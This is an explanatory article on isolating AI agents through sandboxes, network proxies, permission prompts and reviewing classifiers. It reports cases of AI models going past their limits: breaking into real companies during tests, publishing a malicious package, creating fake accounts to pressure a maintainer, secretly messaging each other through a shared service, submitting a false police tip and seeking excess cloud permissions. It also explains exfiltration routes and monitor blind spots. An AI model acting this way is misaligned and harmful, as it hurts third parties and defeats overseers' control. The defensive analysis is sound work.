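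#### Limits on method and volume

Every web request has a method. GET retrieves a page or file, while POST usually submits something, such as a form or an upload. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict an agent to GET and two other methods meant for retrieving information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send data by including it in the address of a GET request.

*Avalon-M1*'s proxy can also check the path, the part of a web address that identifies a page or file within a site. It could allow one package from a registry and refuse the rest. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt it to apply such rules, and the programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the site's. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the domain name that the program supplies. Anthropic advises people who need stronger guarantees to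 install a proxy that does decrypt it.

Limits on traffic volume protect other people's servers from overload. Beam's developers can also send package requests to an internal mirror, their own copy of the registry, so that fewer requests reach the public one. Traffic limits also reduce how much an agent can leak, but secrets can be very small. A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, so a limit of one megabyte per hour would still let an agent leak about 31,000 keys every hour.

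Letting a model download files can defeat the purpose of a task. *Avalon-M1*'s developers wanted their model to learn to repair software, but package registries may already hold the repaired version, which it could download instead. They concluded that each access policy has to suit both the site and the task.

#### Open access

OpenAI labels network access in Codex "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove such labels once its safeguards have improved enough. Even when network access is open in Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy limits the rate of requests and records which sites the agent asked for. These logs can help people investigate a data leak, but only after it has happened.

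Open access makes the most sense for an agent that holds nothing private, such as one that compares published research in a new virtual machine. Keeping private data away from the agent removes a different part of the trifecta. It doesn't protect the people whose sites the agent visits, so limits on the agent's behavior and request rate are still worth having.

### The confinement problem

Blocking every way a program could leak data was hard even before the internet. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, for example to do a calculation, and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to whoever owns the program. Lampson called this the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three groups.

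Storage channels are places where the program can write data for its owner to read later, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are messages the program is supposed to send, such as its bill, whose amount could encode some of the data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, the program could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in speed.

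Forbidding a program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson found that rule "quite impractical" because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel for leaks in even a moderately complex system.

The same applies to an agent behind a filter. If its code may download packages, whoever observes the downloads can learn something from which packages it requests, in what order and when. Each request may be proper, so the filter may not block any of them. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer dictate everything an outsider could observe. That's possible for a program that performs one calculation and sends one bill, but an agent usually needs a network because nobody knows in advance what it will request.

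Lampson argued that a trustworthy system might be feasible. Two years later, Steven Lipner was more doubtful. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he replied that closing storage and legitimate channels would add little overhead, but closing covert channels seemed to require an "unreasonable performance penalty".

Lampson suggested limiting how much information a channel could carry for customers who could tolerate some leakage. That still seems the most practical aim, but how well it works depends on what data the agent holds. At one bit per second, a one-gigabyte customer database would take about 250 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. Capacity limits can protect large collections of data, but people have to keep keys out of the agent's environment.

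### One registry for the payment test

The payment agent has a mild form of all three parts of the trifecta. It can read the company's code, it reads a ticket that customers may have edited, and it needs a download. The engineer could add these lines to its policy:

```
network:       refuse by default
install stage: one package registry, through the proxy
allowed:       the approved package and its known requirements
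method:        GET only
volume:        300 requests, 200 MB
redirects:     only within the registry
test stage:    no network
log:           every request, allowed or refused
```

The harness contacts the model and the tracker from outside the microVM, so neither needs to be on the list. The proxy has to decrypt requests to apply the `allowed` and `method` lines. The `redirects` line is there because a permitted site can forward a request to another site. As with the earlier policy, the engineer would adjust the numbers after a normal run.

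If a customer adds a comment to the ticket telling the agent to upload the payment code to a website, the proxy blocks the upload even if the agent obeys. It also blocks Willison's hypothetical package, disguised as a tool that fetches files for the tests, because that package isn't on the list, even if it comes from the same registry as the approved one. If the approved package turns out to be malicious, it can't contact its author's server during installation or any server during the tests.

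The policy can't ensure that the approved package is safe, because registries carry packages from many publishers. An attacker could write one that works normally in the sandbox but steals card details once the shop is using it. The live servers therefore need their own outbound policy. The registry's operator can also see what the agent requests, but so few files are permitted that the requests reveal very little.

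The restriction is inconvenient for the developer. The agent can't read documentation on the package publisher's website that might explain why the test fails. Tests that contact a payment company's practice service will fail in the sandbox, and so will an installer that downloads a component from elsewhere. The developer then has to decide whether to allow another site, possibly while doing other work. OpenAI admits that finding the right domains can take trial and error.

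*Avalon-M1*'s proxy has an audit mode that records the requests a policy would refuse but lets them through. That would help the engineer write the list, but the network is open during the run, so it's best to use only packages the company already trusts and keep secrets out of the project. For the missing documentation, the engineer could let the agent search a stored copy of the web. That wouldn't require a live connection to the publisher's website, but the agent would read more text written by strangers.

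## When the access an AI has differs from the access people meant to give

The payment agent's policy lists one ticket, one package registry and a handful of folders. That list is the agent's intended access, which is what the people who set it up meant to let it reach. Its effective access is everything it can reach, directly or through other systems. Nobody has a complete list of the agent's effective access, because it depends on the settings, permissions and faults of every system the agent can contact.

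The two often part at a system in the middle. Suppose the company runs its own package mirror and lets the agent use that instead of the public registry:

```
A may reach B:      agent → package mirror
B may reach C:      package mirror → internet
so A may reach C:   agent → package mirror → internet
```

Whether the last line is true depends on how the mirror handles the agent's requests. If it only supplies packages it already holds, the agent can't reach anything beyond it, but if it fetches any address the agent supplies, the agent has internet access in practice. A fault in the mirror could have the same effect even when its settings look correct, so effective access can include routes that nobody has discovered.

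If an agent can contact ten systems, and each system can contact ten others, the agent has up to 100 two-step routes and 1,000 three-step routes to other systems. An engineer who reviews only the agent's own permissions checks ten of the 1,110 possible routes of up to three steps.

An agent can also have less access than people meant to give it. This can also cause problems, because an agent that can't finish its task as planned often looks for another way. In several of the 2026 incidents, agents lacked access they needed and had access that nobody had meant to give them.

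### Access left open by mistake

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. One common test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Models take these tests without the safeguards that block hacking in released products, so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such challenges in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems.

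Anthropic's testing partner Irregular had built the environments. The models were supposed to have access to a private network of made-up machines, and were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have a connection, and the models could use it without getting past any barrier.

In one challenge, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another challenge, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's systems.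 In the last, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour. Otherwise, nobody seems to have noticed anything at the time. Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and halted all its cyber tests the same day. It identified the three cases on July 24 and notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. The earliest intrusion dated from April, but the two organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions.

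That first review covered 141,006 test runs and used an AI agent to search them. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

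Four cases, involving seven runs, out of 481 million transcripts is a very poor guide to what a model will do when it has both an open connection and a reason to attack something, because the initial scan flagged only about 2% of those transcripts. It is more informative that Anthropic had the January transcript for about seven months before anyone knew what was in it.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It set out practices for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, and adopted them internally. Cyber tests now run without internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the environment. Testers should verify this configuration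 before every evaluation.

The most reliable way to verify that a sandbox is cut off from outside networks is probably to test the connection rather than read the settings. A small program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside machine, and the evaluation can be set to start only if the attempt fails. This test would have exposed the open connection whichever company had misunderstood the other. It wouldn't find a less obvious route through another system, so Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

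Anthropic also now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence was false in these tests, and believing it gives a model some reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation. The first still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, and it gives the model a reason to stop when it finds a connection. Prompts should also state which targets and actions are within the exercise, which none of the four prompts had done.

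Testers should also confirm that each challenge can be solved. If the practice target is offline, the agent may look for a substitute, as Opus 4.7 and the research model both did.

Anthropic, like Irregular, had faults in its test environments. It reviewed its recent evaluations and found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. The company has since moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that can block an attempt to leave the environment, end the task and alert a person.

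### Access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a capture-the-flag test in July. This was its normal practice for cyber tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and those actions affected real people and organizations.

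In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. It noticed the behavior in its own test and published a first report on August 4, after a much shorter delay than in Anthropic's cases.

The sandbox worked as configured and gave the model an internet connection, as its owners intended. They didn't intend the model to deceive a stranger, but general internet access allows opening an account under a false name as well as reading a manual. Whether effective access exceeded intended access depends on how precisely the intention is described. If the testers only wanted the model to look things up, they gave it far more access than it needed.

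A proxy that only let the model retrieve pages would have blocked ordinary account registrations and code submissions. It might also have spoiled the test, since some realistic hacking exercises require a model to send data. The institute instead no longer enables internet access by default. For evaluations of unreleased models that need internet access, Anthropic now works with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

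### Access through a permitted service

OpenAI's test environments had no direct internet connection. Agents worked in containers and, depending on the task, had a shell, a browser or the ability to install packages. To install software, they used Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally so that containers wouldn't have to contact public registries. In some tasks, agents could also read web pages through a central cache. OpenAI had intended these services to provide a limited amount of outside material under its control.

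In July, agents taking a hacking test got out to the internet through the package service and then broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

OpenAI's outbound controls had correctly refused a direct connection. The problem was the route in the diagram above, which OpenAI calls a transitive path. Agents were allowed to use the package service, which had broader network access than they did.

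The shared service had given the agents unintended access even before anyone broke into anything. Many agents used the same credential for it, which let them store files as well as download packages. From May, agents in separate sandboxes used this access to leave requests and information for each other, without needing to exploit a flaw.

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem several times before they understood it.

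| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the shared messages, and instances of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the service |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
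| July 5 | The package service had failed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted later use; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity | By July 20 it had connected the activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and begun containment |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed an incident on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected the activity on its own side. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for. An alert also might not have been enough, because staff had one in June and let the test continue.

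#### OpenAI's redesign

The new design assumes that an agent may take over its own sandbox, a shared service or a whole computing cluster. High-risk code must run in virtual machines. Two independent layers control its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such code can still contact, so that none offers an easier way around the limits.

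High-risk workloads must not have internet access, either directly or through another system. They can use at most a cached web service, and only when a particular job needs it. Separate gateways and firewalls enforce these rules, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new routes out. Anderson's 1972 study set the same condition for mainframes.

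Two network layers protect much better than one if their failures are unrelated. If each layer failed to stop one forbidden connection in 100, both would fail about once in 10,000. But both layers are configured to allow requests to permitted services, so the second layer adds no protection when such a service forwards a request to the internet. Hardening the shared services therefore addresses the July incident most directly. The virtual machines are a sensible addition, but they would not by themselves have closed a route that OpenAI had opened on purpose.

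OpenAI also plans to have its models regularly test the new limits and is building a way to stop all evaluations of a given type at once. Parts of the redesign were unfinished when the company described it.

Removing the shared service would be safer still. Anthropic's Fermat project came close to this by installing the software in advance. OpenAI's package service existed because its researchers run many kinds of task and can't always know what an agent will have to install.

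### Why Anthropic cut off internet access in October

By October, Anthropic's continuing review had found more cases, this time including some from ordinary web tasks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories. Claude models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

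In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it came to a page with a tip form for an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". This shows the weakness of granting access to the whole web and then listing exceptions, because whoever wrote the instructions had thought of several ways to cause harm and missed one. An allowlist would have blocked form submissions unless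 somebody had decided to permit them.

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, almost 12 weeks after the model had sent it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

Anthropic considered all these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and found that they had done minimal damage, but it still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". So it acted more because it had been slow to notice the cases than because of the harm they did. In August it had made offline testing the default for hacking tests, where the danger was obvious. The October decision extended the restriction to evaluations that most people would have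 regarded as safe.

The decision is cautious, but it means researchers learn less about how an agent will behave on the live web, because stored pages don't have working forms, changing content or people who respond. The restriction covers internal evaluations but not the products customers use. If a model tends to submit forms when it shouldn't, testing it offline protects the owners of those forms during the tests but could make the tendency harder to discover before release.

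### Failures of isolation and failures of alignment

Many security specialists see these events as familiar failures of isolation. McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls OpenAI's incident a "containment story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments from a single partner. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it described its three cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure.

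The isolation reading explains where the damage occurred. Anthropic acknowledges that an environment without a route to the internet would have prevented the four break-ins, whatever the models tried to do. At OpenAI, the shared credential, the exposed service and the alert that didn't stop the test were the kinds of problems security teams had before AI agents existed. This reading also leads to repairs that engineers can make and check.

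It doesn't explain the institute's test, where the connection was intentional, or why models that found an open connection responded to it so differently.

Anthropic investigated the differences by restarting its models from points in the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It was significantly less likely to proceed when given clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model that had stopped on its own continued the attack in most of the repeats, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

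By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the July explanation. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and had been reckless about harm to others. It also regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The Next Web's summary, that the environment accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it", is therefore too generous to Mythos 5.

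The UK institute's follow-up provides similar evidence. When the institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate didn't fall, although the model, when asked separately, often agreed that such an attack would be harmful. The tendency to go beyond a boundary also appeared during routine work in O'Rahilly and Kaviani's Siren experiments, so it isn't limited to hacking tests.

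Still, none of Anthropic's four cases showed a model with a goal of its own, so "alignment failure" can suggest something more sinister than the evidence supports. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) makes the same observation about both companies' incidents, in which the models seemed focused on finishing the tests they had been given. They gave too much weight to the assigned task, or too little to other people, which is a different problem from a hidden plan and may be easier to reduce. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

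Instructions and the surrounding software can also greatly change how a model behaves. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside a hacking exercise could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when they ran with the software harness and standing instructions from its released coding agent. The same model can therefore appear badly or tolerably aligned depending on the test setup.

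The two readings also overlap, because poor isolation during training can teach a model bad habits. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had trained during the period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that unauthorized communication between agents occurred at a fairly constant rate throughout, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, increased sharply. An access mistake that lasts a few weeks may therefore still affect the model's behavior after engineers correct the settings.

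Anthropic tested a related idea by training a model on 80 practice environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. This doesn't prove that flawed training caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it was the only cause.

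The isolation reading is the better guide to what people should do when an agent needs no outside access. Once people deliberately open a connection, they depend much more on the model's judgment and on noticing when that judgment fails. Both can fail for the same reason. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

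## Who approves an action: people, rules and other models

The OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue in June had seen only part of what was happening. An engineer who clicks "allow" on a prompt has often seen only part of what is happening, too.

People can approve a kind of action in advance or approve each action as it comes. The payment agent's policy relies mostly on advance approval. For example, the engineer decided once that the agent may run the tests. With a permission prompt, a person decides on a single action just before the agent takes it. Advance approval takes less attention, but someone has to foresee the cases. A decision made at a prompt can take into account what has happened so far, but the prompt arrives while the person is doing something else.

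### What an approver needs to know

Suppose the harness shows the engineer the command `npm install`, followed by the name of the package from ticket 4127, and asks whether to allow it. To make a real decision, the engineer needs to know exactly what the agent will do, what it will do it to, what effects that will have, and whether anyone can undo them. A better request might look like this:

```
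action:     install payment package, version 5.2.0 (new to this project)
source:     public registry; the company has not used this publisher
effects:    changes the package list; runs the publisher's install program
undo:       restore the list, delete the microVM
reason:     ticket 4127 recommends it; a customer last edited the ticket
no answer:  refuse after 30 minutes
```

The `reason` line is the most likely to change the engineer's mind, and its content can't be inferred from the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem for agents, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. The harness must also run exactly what it showed, so Silverlock's model freezes each request before checking it.

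According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt is a raw command on a single line. File edits and plans come with more informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt had told the user too little.

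### What a 93% approval rate shows

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't show whether users read the prompts, though people often cite it as proof that they don't. Most requests are for harmless actions such as running tests, which a perfectly careful user would approve. If one request in 100 deserved a refusal, that user would approve 99%, and a 93% rate would mean people were refusing too often. The 97% rate that Anthropic reported in August doesn't show whether users read the prompts either. The rise could reflect less care, better agents or a different mix of users.

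To measure how carelessly people approve actions, a study must include actions they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

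Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. But the testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and developers who rejected four times as many would still have approved nearly half.

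Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, so people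 probably review requests less carefully than the figures suggest.

People do pay attention to some requests. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, to delete or to gain privileges. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language. However, many rejections may mean only that the user wanted something different.

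Asking for approval more often can make oversight less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve with every request, and finds that the safest policy sends fewer requests than it could. This result comes from a model rather than from real reviewers, but the tester study is consistent with it.

### Rules and sandboxes

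Fixed rules are the oldest alternative to human approval. A rule can allow an action, refuse it or require the harness to ask, and a program applies it the same way every time. Getting people to write good rules is difficult. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program to run, which comes close to allowing everything. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one that always let Codex start another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

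In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people without software backgrounds would do better with plain-language rules. 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on a model to review the actions. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

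The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than those who approved actions one by one and 14.5 points less than the model. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's three conditions differed in several ways, so the study doesn't establish why the rule-writers were more lenient when answering prompts. It does show that choosing "ask" only postpones the decision. Someone who already knows that an agent shouldn't send messages during a task is better off choosing "never".

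A harness with a sandbox needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox's limits, which is why Claude Code's permission requests fell so sharply when Anthropic added one.

### How auto mode decides

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen another mode. Anthropic describes the steps roughly as follows:

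1. The harness applies the fixed rules described earlier, under which file reads and project edits run unchecked. It ignores any user rule broad enough to allow every program.
2. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls.
3. The classifier gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs.
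4. If the verdict is to block, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and guidance on what counts as permission. For example, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorize a repair.

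The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive earlier results, which keeps planted instructions away from it, though the agent still reads them. Without this information, the classifier sometimes can't determine what an action will affect. If the agent cancels a job by number, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or a guess.

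Anthropic published these error rates:

| What Anthropic tested | Error | First verdict only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from its staff's sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets more of the harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

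Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether a code repository is public. It also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending secrets outside. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, changes of this kind reduced the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

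#### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

The rates of 17% and 0.4% come from real use, so they are the best ones for an estimate. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, and ten of them are harmful:

```
harmful actions missed:     10 × 17%       = 1.7
harmful actions blocked:    10 × 83%       = 8.3
harmless actions blocked:   9,990 × 0.4%   ≈ 40
```

The classifier would block about 48 actions, and only around one in six of those would be harmful. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%.

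Using only the first verdict would reduce the expected misses to 0.7 but raise the false alarms to about 849. People who performed like Anthropic's testers would miss between eight and nine of the ten. The classifier's miss rate is uncertain because 52 cases is a small sample. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or between one and three misses.

Forty false alarms are tolerable because the agent usually has to make only one more attempt after each. But anyone who checks the log of blocked actions will find that most were harmless, and may soon stop reading it carefully.

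### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that these limits stay the same, and the only change is that a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews requests to go beyond them.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

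In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still misled it. They also do not claim that it protects against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

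### When the request is vague

An independent test produced much worse figures for both products. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the agents' actions went beyond what the tasks permitted. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of those actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%.

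The benchmark's limits were deliberately vague. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own, and a careful colleague would have asked whose files the user meant. Of the 143 actions outside the limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier result, so the reviewers had no way to know about it.

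Yang and colleagues then extended each request with a sentence that named the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. They resubmitted the same actions to the reviewers without running them.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
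| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The sentence stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, while using a stronger reviewing model did not consistently do so. It helped the agents even more. They proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated. These sentences came from the answer key, and real users will write less complete ones, but the result suggests that spending a minute on the request helps more than answering many prompts later.

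Some of the remaining errors arose because Codex's reviewer let limited damage make up for weak authorization. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually noting that the damage would be small or reversible. Those are sensible grounds for rating an action's risk, but they don't give the agent permission to take it, for example to delete a colleague's files.

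The verdicts also varied, whereas a fixed rule would have given the same answers each time. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times, with the original requests, and approved 13, then 10, then 16.

### When people stay in control

People stay in control when a model reviews actions if they set the limits and the model can only refuse actions within them. In the payment agent's microVM, a mistaken approval can't give a command network access during the tests or open a second ticket, because the model can't change those limits. People also need to be able to see the model's decisions and overrule them.

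The model makes the decision when it has to work out whose files a vague request meant, or which commands may run outside the sandbox. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewing model they have little or no control over. Anthropic does let organizations specify which repositories, storage and domains its classifier should trust. This returns part of the decision to people, although a model still interprets what they wrote.

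Handing the decision to a model may still be an improvement, given how the testers performed. Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise turn prompts off, and advises them to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. A reviewing model can also miss the same problems as the agent, as the monitor did when it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning about the simulation.

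### Actions that should always reach a person

Asking a person is worth the interruption if

h × c × D > t

Asking a person to approve an action is worthwhile if the chance that the action is harmful, times the chance that the person would catch it, times the damage it would do, exceeds the cost of the interruption. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, the person catches about 13.5% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and the interruption takes a dollar's worth of time. Asking is then worthwhile only if the damage would exceed about $7,400. If the person would catch half of the harmful requests, the threshold falls to $2,000. Most routine commands could do far less damage than that, and asking about them also makes people less likely to catch the harmful requests.

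Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, usually justify stopping to ask a person for approval, because nobody can reduce the damage afterwards. Often the harness can make a backup first, so that it doesn't need to ask.

Public actions include publishing code, emailing a customer and submitting a form. They affect people who never agreed to deal with an agent, and a later apology doesn't undo them. Someone reviewing Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip before it was sent could easily have stopped it.

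An organization can set a spending limit and have an ordinary program check each request against it. The limit should apply to the running total, or an agent could make a hundred small purchases without alerting anyone.

The case against leaving approval to a classifier alone is strongest for actions that widen the agent's own permissions, such as creating a credential, changing its settings or adding a site to its allowlist. The possible damage then includes everything the new permission allows. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier caught the attempt, but it misses some actions.

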